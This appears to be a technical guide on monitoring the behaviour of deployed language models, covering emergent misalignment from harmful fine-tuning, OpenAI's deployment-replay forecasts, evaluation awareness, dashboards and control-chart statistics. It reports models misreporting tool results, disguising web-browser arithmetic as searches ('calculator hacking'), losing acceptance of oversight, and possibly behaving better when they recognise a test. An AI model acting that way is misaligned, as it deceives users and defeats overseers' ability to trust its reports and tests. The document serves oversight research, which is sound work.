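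The same arithmetic limits what "no change" can mean. With reasoning on, the copy of Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers scored 1.2 points below the baseline, and the 90% confidence interval lay within 3 points of zero. An operator who can tolerate a 3-point change could treat that as no change. With reasoning off, the copy trained on 25% harmful answers scored 4.7 points below the baseline. This wasn't statistically significant either, but the test couldn't rule out a fall of more than 5 points, so it would be wrong to call the model unchanged.

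### Two cases of false reassurance

Before the main experiments, Kaplan tried a broader test of seven traits on Qwen with reasoning on. The copy trained entirely on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall, a difference well within the noise. But its self-interest score fell by about 18 points, and its acceptance of oversight fell by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline.

If the seven traits counted equally, those two falls alone would lower the average by about 5 points, so small rises in other traits must have offset part of them. The 95% interval for the change in the overall score ran from a fall of 8.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so it was weak evidence of stability even without the separate trait results. Kaplan then wrote new self-interest questions, because a trait chosen for its large movement in a small sample has probably moved partly by chance. Scores on the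 new questions fell by 12 points, a smaller but still clear drop.

The other case is more surprising. The table shows the change in the self-interest score, in percentage points, compared with the copy trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
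| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen looked unaffected until at least three quarters of its training answers were harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights got steadily worse as that share rose. The copy trained on 75% harmful answers gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Measurements of the model's internal activity also rose with the share of harmful training answers, which suggests that the training had changed the model even when it looked unaffected.

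A little reasoning concealed most of the change. At the 75% dose, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the fall in self-interest from 21 points to 5. Qwen doesn't seem to have been hiding bad intentions behind polite answers, because its written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, may have mainly altered the answers Qwen gives without reasoning first. Reasoning may also allow Qwen's original safety training to take effect.

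The test with reasoning on was accurate for users who have reasoning on, but it gives false reassurance when an operator tests one setting and deploys another. Operators often shorten reasoning to save time and money, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026. They should therefore run the test at every setting they offer.

It is unknown how far these findings apply to large commercial models. Kaplan tested two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, which he had deliberately changed, and covered three of the eight traits he had planned. Most doses had only one training run. Scores varied between servers by up to about 3 points, as much as the smallest shift the test is supposed to detect with reasoning on, and the 3-point limit for the 75% copy doesn't allow for this variation. A 30-point gap is far too large to be explained by differences between servers.

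### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Kaplan's questions are artificial, so they can't show how often users would encounter a behaviour. OpenAI tried to forecast this before release by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT traffic. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
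2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named yet.
4. Have an AI judge label each response for the known kinds. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on real traffic and compare.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. It leaves out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as business accounts, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file.

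OpenAI tracked 20 categories of model behaviour. Eleven concern content such as hate, sexual material, help with violence, or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine include inventing facts, misreporting what a tool returned, claiming to have finished work that isn't done, and reasoning that mentions being in an evaluation.

Replay correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%). These cases cover nine categories of forbidden content over three launches, and include only those where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before, got 7 of the 13 right. Across all the tracked categories, again counting only large changes, replay was right 84% of the time.

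The 92% covers only rates that changed by a factor of 1.5. Nobody knows before a launch which rates those will be, so the figure overstates how far a developer can trust a given forecast. Across all 27 cases, replay was right in 20, or 74%, and the older test in 16. A developer can, however, see before a launch where replay forecasts a large change. By the paper's rounded figures, there were 12 such cases, and replay got the direction right in 10. One of the two failures was serious. Replay forecast that GPT-5.2 would help with violent wrongdoing less than half as often as GPT-5.1, but the real rate rose by about a quarter.

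### How close the forecasts came

For GPT-5.4, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, which matches the figure for all the forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of about 7 or 15. The average conceals some large misses. These are six of the 20 categories, as rates per 100,000 responses:

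| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay forecast the threefold rise in misreported tool results almost exactly, but overall it did only about as well as assuming no change. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in 8, though an assumption of no change is bound to do badly in those.

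GPT-5.1 brought a new habit that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment OpenAI knew of in this traffic. Williams and colleagues later found the habit by running their automatic search on replayed conversations, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. This is one success, found in retrospect, with a fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the replay-based forecast was that the habit would nearly vanish, but the real rate was 21 times higher than forecast.

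Most of the largest errors came from the replay software. The researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since the model and the traffic were the same, the rates should have matched those in production, but in several categories they didn't. With a perfect copy of the production system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has since fixed the main suspected cause, a difference in the software used to generate responses.

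Conversations that involve tools are harder to replay, because a web page or a folder of code may have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' replies for 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. When this model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a store of past tool results, a judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the judge did so 11.6% of the time.

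OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but it replaced the forecasts it had registered on 6 March 2026. The team improved the software after the launch and made the replacement on 20 April, before looking at the outcomes. After looking, it found a mistake in its estimates from the older test. With the mistake corrected, replay led that test in 6 of 9 categories instead of 8, a modest lead. The paper discloses both the replacement and the correction.

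### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, so OpenAI tested whether WildChat, the public collection, could be used instead. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last response in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error with WildChat was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private traffic. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

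Outsiders' estimates are useful for rough comparisons but too imprecise for tracking modest changes. They are typically wrong by a factor of more than two, so they can't reliably show a rise of 50%. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's judge uses to decide, for example, whether the model knew that a fact was false. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance.

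WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the test on five models and found much larger errors in the six categories most closely tied to agent work. They put these errors at about 37 times those in other categories, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.6-fold average they report for all misaligned behaviour. Larger errors in the agent categories are still plausible, because short chats contain few tasks that an agent could falsely claim to have finished.

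### What replay misses

Replay shows one new response to a past conversation, so it can't show how users will react. If a new model is more flattering, people may confide in it more and later ask riskier questions. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model, which may have set a tone that the new one continues. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. That is some reassurance for their 20 categories, but less for behaviour that develops over a long conversation. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests in ChatGPT, for example, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most often on turn 4 and GPT-5 near the end of the conversation.

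Old traffic also lacks new uses, such as requests for a tool that OpenAI hasn't launched yet, and familiar uses change with the seasons and the news. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than it changed between that model and the next. Changes in use weren't the only cause, because OpenAI was also editing system prompts during these periods. Still, a developer should replay the most recent traffic it has.

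Measuring very rare behaviour requires very large samples. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has about a one in ten chance of containing a single case. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Developers therefore still need tests that deliberately provoke rare and dangerous behaviour, even though these tests don't measure how often it occurs.

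### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will fail less often on the test set than with real users. A comparison of two versions can still be fair if both recognise the test equally often and react in the same way. But if the new version recognises tests more often, its score may improve while its behaviour with real users stays the same or gets worse.

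Models can easily recognise most standard tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 produce responses in several settings, then asked a separate copy whether each conversation came from a test. They also checked how often the model discussed how it was being overseen or graded in its reasoning.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
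| Replayed ChatGPT traffic | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming against overseers | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 29.1% |

Replayed conversations resemble real traffic more closely than a fixed test set does, which is their clearest advantage. If GPT-5.2 can't tell replayed conversations from real ones, it is unlikely to behave differently in them.

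The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Kaplan cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to do this, so the effect is possible. He also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they mention being tested. In OpenAI's tests for cheating, a monitoring model gave reasoning about oversight an average score of 73 out of 100 for its influence on decisions, but that score depends on one model's assessment of another's reasoning. A stronger test would compare behaviour with and without the clues that reveal the test.

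Kaplan's own questions were easy to recognise as tests, with an average rating of 6 out of 7 for resemblance. Scores on the self-interest questions that looked most like tests changed no more or less than scores on the others. Talk of being tested was most common, at 75% of prompts, when he put 100 examples of harmful advice in the original Qwen's prompt, but its self-interest score barely moved. These results suggest that awareness of being tested didn't produce the changes he measured. He had no questions that looked real, so the results can't show how the models would have answered them.

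An operator with access to real traffic can make that comparison by running both methods on each new version. If failures become less common on the fixed set but not in replayed conversations, the model may have learned to recognise the test, or the fixed set may cover different situations. Reading the responses that improved on the fixed set, along with any reasoning the operator can see, would help distinguish these explanations.

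## Laying out the dashboard and setting alerts

A rise in refusals can come from the model, its instructions, its users or the judge. Staff can narrow down the cause faster if the live rates, the fixed-test results and the list of recent releases sit on one page, with the same dates along the bottom. Such pages are apparently uncommon. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations can reliably assess the quality of live output beyond error rates and response times.

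### Seven panels and the decisions they serve

| Panel | What it shows | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Production rates | Each behaviour's daily rate, with an uncertainty band | Whether to investigate |
| Fixed tests | Each version's results on unchanged prompts, at every reasoning setting on offer | Whether to hold back a release |
| User reactions | Interruptions, complaints and low ratings | Where to look for problems nobody has defined yet |
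| Segments | The same rates by product, language, task and model version | Which team should act, and for which users |
| Release markers | A line at the time of each change | Which change to suspect first |
| Sample sizes | Responses judged and cases found, under each point | Whether to wait for more data |
| Examples | A link from each point to the responses behind it | Whether to fix the model or the measure |

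The uncertainty band should account for the judge's error rates as well as the sample size. The counts under each point show when a rise comes from only a few cases.

The first two panels are most useful when their trends differ. If the production rate rises but the fixed-test results don't change, the users may have changed, or the test set may not cover the fault. If the fixed-test results get worse but the production rate stays level, users may seldom ask the kind of question that got worse results, or a change in the traffic mix may be hiding the problem.

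Dashboards need release markers for every layer of the system. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists sources of drift other than users' prompts: the model, the document retrieval system, the tools, the user feedback loop and the refusal policy. New judges and edited queries need markers too. A gradual release needs a shaded band instead of a line, since users are split between the old and new versions for a day or more.

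The link to examples should open a random selection of flagged responses and a few unflagged ones. If it opens the worst cases, even a normal week will look alarming. Where privacy rules prevent staff from reading ordinary conversations, the link can open only conversations that users submitted as feedback, which are unlikely to be typical.

### TraceLab, a public dashboard of agent logs

*TraceLab*, from the University of Washington research group SyFI, shows some of this in practice. The group built it to help engineers design servers for coding agents, but much of the layout would also suit someone monitoring behaviour. TraceLab's data run to July 2026 and cover 52 users, 8,058 sessions and 665,453 agent steps in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

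*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes software that converts Claude Code and Codex session logs, which are saved in different formats, into a table with one row per step. A step is one call to the model, together with any tool calls that result. Steps make up requests, each of which runs from a user's message to the agent's final answer, and requests make up sessions. An analyst can therefore calculate rates per step, request or session without collecting new data.

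Each metric has a page with its definition, its counts and the command that recalculates it. One such metric is compaction, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary because the model is running out of room. SyFI counts a compaction when three things happen:

- The model's input shrinks by at least 64,000 tokens in one step.
- Before shrinking, it was at least 75% of the session's maximum.
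- It doesn't return to 75% of its former size within three steps.

By this definition, 4.4% of Claude sessions and 17.4% of Codex sessions had at least one compaction. Anyone who distrusts the thresholds can change them and rerun the command.

TraceLab also reports medians and 90th percentiles beside its averages, which can differ greatly. In Claude Code, the average wait for the user's next message was 40 minutes, but the median was 2 minutes and 90% of waits were under about 15 minutes. A few very long waits, presumably overnight, pull the average above almost all of the data. A chart of the average alone would mostly track how often people left sessions idle for long periods.

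The comparison between providers pools about ten months of data, so it can't show when anything changed. The mix of models grouped under "Claude" also changed. Opus 4.7 made up 63.1% of the earlier Claude data that Zhu and colleagues describe, but by July the most common model was Opus 4.8, at 46.4%. To detect a change in behaviour, a dashboard would need a separate line for each model.

TraceLab's shared rows contain tool names and times but no messages, commands or file paths. An analyst could use them to calculate Ben Vanik's ratio of reads to edits for Claude Code each week, but couldn't tell whether the model had read a file before editing it. The analyst also couldn't detect refusals, flattery or false claims from this data.

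### When the traffic mix hides a rise

Suppose an assistant refuses 1% of coding requests and 5% of health questions. Over a few months both rates rise by half, while coding grows from 80% of the traffic to 95%.

| | Share before | Refusal rate before | Share after | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 1.0% | 95% | 1.5% |
| Health | 20% | 5.0% | 5% | 7.5% |
| All traffic | 100% | 1.8% | 100% | 1.8% |

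The total refusal rate was 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, and it is now 0.95 × 1.5% + 0.05 × 7.5% = 1.8%. Every kind of user is refused more often than before, but the line for all traffic is flat.

To reveal the rise, the operator keeps the old shares and applies them to the new rates:

fixed-mix rate = sum over segments of (baseline share × current rate)

This gives 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 7.5% = 2.7%, which is 50% higher than 1.8%. The dashboard should plot both the ordinary rate, which shows how often users meet a refusal, and the fixed-mix rate, which is a better guide to whether the model has changed.

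Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it gives heavy weight to a segment that now has little data. In a random sample of 10,000 responses, only about 500 would concern health. The fixed-mix rate would have a margin of error of about 0.50 percentage points, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary rate. If the operator instead sampled 2,000 health responses and 8,000 coding responses, the fixed-mix rate's margin would fall to 0.31.

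The choice of mix matters when the segments move in opposite directions. If refusals rose from 1% to 1.5% in coding but fell from 5% to 4% in health, a mix with 80% coding would show a rise from 1.8% to 2.0%, and an even mix would show a fall from 3.0% to 2.75%. Both results are correct, so the operator should choose the mix in advance and also show the segments separately. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, go further and argue on fairness grounds that limits on serious failures should hold for each affected group, because a system can meet them on average while one group suffers far more failures.

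Reweighting also can't correct for a change within a segment. If people who used to ask about diet now ask about drug doses, the health rate may rise even though the model and the share of health questions haven't changed. New uses are also a problem, because a product that didn't exist in the baseline period has no baseline share to apply.

### Control limits

Factories have long used control charts to decide whether a change in the share of faulty goods is worth investigating. The chart has a centre line at the normal rate and a limit on each side, usually three standard errors away. For a rate *p* and a sample of *n* responses, the limits are:

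*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the normal rate is 2% and the operator judges 10,000 responses a day, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 10,000), or 0.14 percentage points. Limits set three standard errors either side of the normal rate are about 1.58% and 2.42%. With 1,000 responses a day they would be 0.67% and 3.33%, and the rate could rise by half, to 3%, without reaching the upper limit.

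The formula assumes that the rate varies only because of chance in drawing the sample. With ten similar responses from each conversation, as in the earlier example, the limits would be much too narrow, and an unchanged model's rate would cross them about one day in eight. The problem is worse for a company that counts every response. With 100 million responses a day, the limits would be 1.996% and 2.004%, and the ordinary difference between a Tuesday and a Sunday would probably set off an alert.

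An operator can avoid this by replacing the standard error with the standard deviation of the daily rates over a stable period. It also helps to set a minimum change worth acting on, because a real change of 0.01 points rarely justifies waking an engineer.

Rare behaviours need different limits because their counts are lopsided. If a day's sample contains two cases on average, the upper three-standard-error limit is 6.2. Chance alone will produce seven or more cases on about 0.45% of days, over three times the intended rate. The lower limit is below zero, so a fall cannot trigger an alert. The operator can use exact probabilities for the count or add up a week's cases before checking.

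### Cumulative sums for small, lasting changes

Control limits treat each day separately, so they are slow to catch a small change that lasts. A cumulative-sum chart adds up the daily excesses over the normal rate. The quality-control version of the formula, which *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) traces to work by Page in 1954, is:

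*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *K*)

Here *xₜ* is today's rate, *μ* is the normal rate and *K* is an allowance for noise. The sum, *S*, starts at zero and can't go below it, so a run of low rates can't offset later high ones. An alert fires when *S* exceeds a chosen threshold, *H*. A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects falls.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, advises setting *K* to half the shift the operator wants to catch. For a rise of one standard error, from 2% to 2.14%, *K* is 0.07 points. If *H* is five standard errors, or 0.70 points, a steady rate of 2.14% adds 0.07 points a day to the running total, which reaches *H* after ten days. The table shows the average number of days before an alert, assuming a constant standard error.

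| True rate | Upper control limit | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00% (no change) | 741 | 930 |
| 2.07% | 161 | 38 |
| 2.14% | 44 | 10 |
| 2.28% | 6 | 4 |
| 2.42% | 2 | 3 |

The cumulative sum detects the rise to 2.14% about four times as fast as the control limit, with slightly fewer false alarms. SAS's *XCHART Statement* reports the same fourfold advantage for a shift of this size. The control limit is slightly faster for a large jump, so it makes sense to run both.

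### Baselines that roll forward

Many monitoring systems compare today with the previous week or month. This baseline adapts to seasons and new uses, but it also adapts to a slow decline.

Suppose a failure rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.01 percentage points a day. The average of the previous seven days equals the rate four days ago, so it is always 0.04 points below the current rate. After 100 days the rate has reached 3%, but the gap is still 0.04 points, far short of the 0.42 that would trigger an alert. A cumulative sum measured against the same moving average would also miss the rise, because the gap is smaller than the allowance of 0.07 points. Against a fixed baseline of 2%, the rate would cross the upper control limit by day 43 at the latest, ignoring chance variation.

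Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found a similar trade-off in simulated groups of agents, where fixed limits raised alarms about ordinary learning and rolling limits missed an agent that turned bad slowly. An operator can use a rolling baseline to catch sudden changes and a fixed one to catch drift. The fixed baseline could be the month after a release that staff have checked carefully. If staff reset it at every release, it becomes a rolling baseline. Three releases that each add 0.3 percentage points would then all stay within the limits, although together they raise the rate from 2% to 2.9%.

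A fixed baseline is reliable only if the model was behaving normally during the period it comes from. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this problem in monitoring for declines in models' answers over a long conversation. The decline began on the first turn, so the data used to define normal behaviour already included it. In versions of the test without this early decline, cumulative-sum limits developed on GPT-4o mini caught only 6 of 18 declining conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. These changes occurred within conversations rather than over weeks, but operators will probably still need to recalculate the limits for each new model.

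### Counting false alarms

A stable rate crosses three-standard-error limits about 0.27% of the time, or once in 370 checks, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. One chart checked daily would therefore give about one false alarm a year. But a company that tracks 19 behaviours in 10 segments has 190 charts, which would give 190 × 0.0027 = 0.51 false alarms a day, or about one every two days. Staff who investigate alerts that often and find nothing will soon stop investigating.

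Widening the limits to four standard errors would reduce false alarms across the same 190 series to about one every 83 days. It would also raise the upper limit for the 2% rate from 2.42% to 2.56%, so a jump to 2.42% would trigger an alert on about 18% of days instead of half of them. Another option is to require two days in a row beyond the same three-standard-error limit, which reduces false alarms to about one every four years but delays every alert by at least a day. A sensible compromise is to use tight limits for the few behaviours that could seriously hurt someone and wide ones for the rest.

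Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked almost the same number of series every hour. For more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 API services and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to possible first tokens of the reply. Each hour they compared the latest 24 readings with the 24 before. With an alert threshold of three standard deviations, they would have had about six false alarms a day if the readings were normally distributed. They instead required a reading to be 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above a fixed minimum.

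This left 37 suspected changes, and Chauvin and colleagues couldn't establish how many were real. When they wrote to some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. The method compares one day with the next, so it would probably miss a gradual change.

These calculations concern the chance of a false alarm on each check. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead limits the chance of *any* false alarm over the whole monitoring period, by combining a few human labels with many automatic ones. In one simulated test of question answering, with the limit set at 15%, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 280 and the alert came at about step 500, compared with 530 for a similar method that used only human labels. The guarantee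 is useful, but an operator who needs to catch a harmful change within days may prefer earlier alerts, even with more false alarms.

### Measuring change across several outcomes

A chart of one behaviour can miss a change in the others. Suppose a judge sorts responses into four categories, before and after a release:

| | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Question to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
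| Before | 90% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| After | 86% | 8% | 3% | 3% |

The refusal rate is level, but users get fewer full answers. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, recommend two measures of the distance between such distributions. If *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of category *i* before and after, the total variation distance is:

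TV = ½ × sum of |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

In the example it is ½ × (4 + 2 + 0 + 2) = 4%, so at least 4% of responses would have to change category to turn the first distribution into the second.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with *m*, the average of the two:

JS = ½ × sum of *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ × sum of *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

It also runs from 0 to 1, but it gives more weight to categories that appear or vanish. In the example it is 0.005, which is harder to interpret than 4%.

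Neither distance shows which way the answers shifted. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a Gemini model 50 times for the best album ever, and it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time and *Abbey Road* otherwise. The share choosing *The Dark Side of the Moon* rose to 100% when the prompt presented the user as a woman and fell to 80% when it presented the user as Spanish. The total variation distance was 0.10 in both cases. Two batches of 50 answers to the original question would also differ by about 0.05 on average, purely by chance.

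The distances also depend on how the operator groups the answers. In another test, the model had to rate a borrower whose correct rating was medium risk. Some replies began with "High risk" and then corrected themselves. If Garcia-Lorite and Merino counted the first rating, those replies were wrong, but if they counted the whole reply, every answer to that prompt was right.

Overall shares can also stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose the old version refuses 30 harmful prompts in a test set of 1,000, and the new version answers those and refuses 30 harmless ones. The refusal rate is 3% both times and both distances are zero. Abbas and colleagues propose a measure that would catch this, the share of test prompts whose outcome changed:

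*D* = (prompts where the old and new outcomes differ) ÷ (all prompts)

Here *D* is 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6%. Staff can then read those 60 prompts, which is more useful than knowing the total.

*D* can't detect a change in content when the outcome stays the same, so an assistant that starts giving customers the wrong refund policy still counts as answering. *D* also includes random variation between runs. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts are borderline and the model refuses each of them half the time, *D* will be about 5% between two runs of the same version. A null test shows how much of *D* is noise.

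### What to do after an alert

Suppose the fixed-mix refusal rate jumps one Wednesday from 2.0% to 2.8%. The steps below start with the cheapest explanations to check.

1. **Check the logging and the judge.** Count the responses that reached the database. If a fault loses 30% of ordinary responses but keeps all the refusals, perhaps because refusals are shorter, a true rate of 2.0% will appear as 2.8%. Then have the current judge rescore a stored sample from a quiet week, to rule out a change in the judge.
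2. **Compare segments.** A rise in one language or product points to something specific to it, much as the concentration of goblins in one personality setting did for OpenAI. A similar rise everywhere, starting in the same hour, suggests a shared cause such as the model, the servers or the judge.
3. **Match the release markers.** Plot the rate by the hour and see what went live just before the rise. A match is only a lead, because a company that changes something every day will find a recent release before any alert. If the release reached users in stages, compare those who had it with those who didn't over the same hours.
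4. **Read examples.** Mix 50 flagged responses from before the alert with 50 from after it, hide the dates and have staff label them. They may find that the new refusals are correct, because users have begun asking for something the policy forbids.
5. **Reproduce the change.** Run the affected prompts several times on the old and new systems, changing one layer at a time. If the old instructions with the new weights still give the higher rate, the instructions aren't the main cause.
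6. **Roll back.** Undo the suspected change for a random half of users first, if the harm is mild enough to allow it. If refusals fall only in that half, the operator has found the cause. If they don't fall in either, the search continues.

When the behaviour could seriously harm someone, the operator should roll back the release as soon as step 1 rules out a measurement fault, and investigate afterwards. An unnecessary rollback usually means losing some improvements and a day or two of work, though the harm is greater if the release also fixed a security problem.

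A business that uses another company's model can do most of this but can't see the provider's release markers or undo its changes. It can return to an older version if the provider still offers one, or send affected requests to a different model. Outsiders like Chauvin and colleagues have even less information. Their method can't distinguish a new model from a change in the servers, and they suggest using its alerts to trigger more expensive tests.

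## Steady averages during a real decline in service

An alert can start an investigation only if the decline shows up on a chart. Twice between August 2025 and April 2026, Claude got worse for many users while Anthropic's routine tests found nothing wrong. Both times, complaints led the company to the faults.

### Three serving faults in August 2025

Anthropic traced the first decline to three faults in its servers. The weights hadn't changed.

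The first fault was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens, and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing accidentally sent many more short requests to these servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and it had reached every platform by 18 September.

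The second was the misconfiguration that put Thai and Chinese words into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. It lasted from 25 to 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

The third bug can be traced to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, because parts of the calculation ran at different levels of precision and produced different results for which token that was. They added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 after rewriting the code in a way they believed fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 but could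 not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, where it undid the change as a precaution.

Anthropic's public notices show how finding one fault can make others harder to see. The first notice, which IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces, appeared on 29 August and covered only a drop in Opus quality that had ended the day before, when Anthropic rolled back a software release. The dates match those of the second fault, so the company had probably fixed Opus while Sonnet 4 still had the same problem. The load change that spread the routing error also came on 29 August. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) disclosed two more faults on 9 September and added Opus 3 to the affected models three days later. Willison (2025) points out in *Anthropic status* that the first notice covered 56.5 hours, while the Sonnet 4 fault lasted almost a month.

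### Why a fault in 0.8% of requests barely moves the average

Anthropic hasn't published failure rates for the misrouted requests. Suppose that 10% of Sonnet 4's responses normally fail in some way and that 30% of the misrouted ones did. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate becomes:

0.992 × 10% + 0.008 × 30% = 10.16%

To put a rise of size *d* three standard errors above a normal rate *p*, an operator needs this many responses:

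*n* = 9 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here that is 9 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.0016², or about 316,000 responses. Even then, the measured rate would cross the limit only about half the time, because it is as likely to fall below 10.16% as above. The formula also assumes the operator knows the normal rate exactly. Comparing two samples instead would take about twice as many responses from each period.

The number falls with the square of the affected share:

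| Share of requests affected | Overall failure rate | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 10.16% | 316,000 |
| 4% | 10.8% | 12,700 |
| 16% | 13.2% | 790 |

A modest daily sample could therefore have caught the fault on 31 August but would almost certainly have missed it during the first three weeks. A fixed test set has the same problem, because only 0.8% of its prompts reach the wrong servers if they go through the ordinary routing, and none do if they go to a separate test server.

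A log that records which type of server answered each request makes the problem far easier to detect. Short requests handled by the long-input servers fail 30% of the time instead of 10%, and a few dozen responses are enough to show the difference. A random sample of 5,000 would contain about 40 such responses. But staff would have to think of splitting the data by server type, and each extra split adds false alarms.

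### Counting users instead of requests

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. This is compatible with the much lower figures of 0.8% and 16%, because each person can make many requests. If each request has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who makes 50 requests has a 33% chance (1 − 0.992⁵⁰) of at least one misrouting. Most of the people affected would have only one misrouted request among their 50, and might not notice it.

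Some users got much worse service than others because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. An average over all requests is the same whether a thousand people each get one bad answer or twenty people each get fifty.

A per-user measure can detect this kind of decline. In the extreme case, 0.8% of users are stuck on the wrong servers for all 50 of their requests. At the normal failure rate of 10%, about 0.3% of users have at least 12 failures, compared with 86% of the stuck users. The share of all users with at least 12 failures therefore rises from 0.3% to 1.0%, while the failure rate per response rises only from 10% to 10.16%. By the same formula as before, about 600 users would be enough to detect the rise in that share. They produce 30,000 responses, a tenth of the number needed to detect the change in the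 average failure rate.

The advantage depends on the routing being sticky. If the misrouted requests had been spread evenly across users, hardly anyone would have had 12 failures because of them, and this measure would have stayed almost level too.

### Why Anthropic's checks passed

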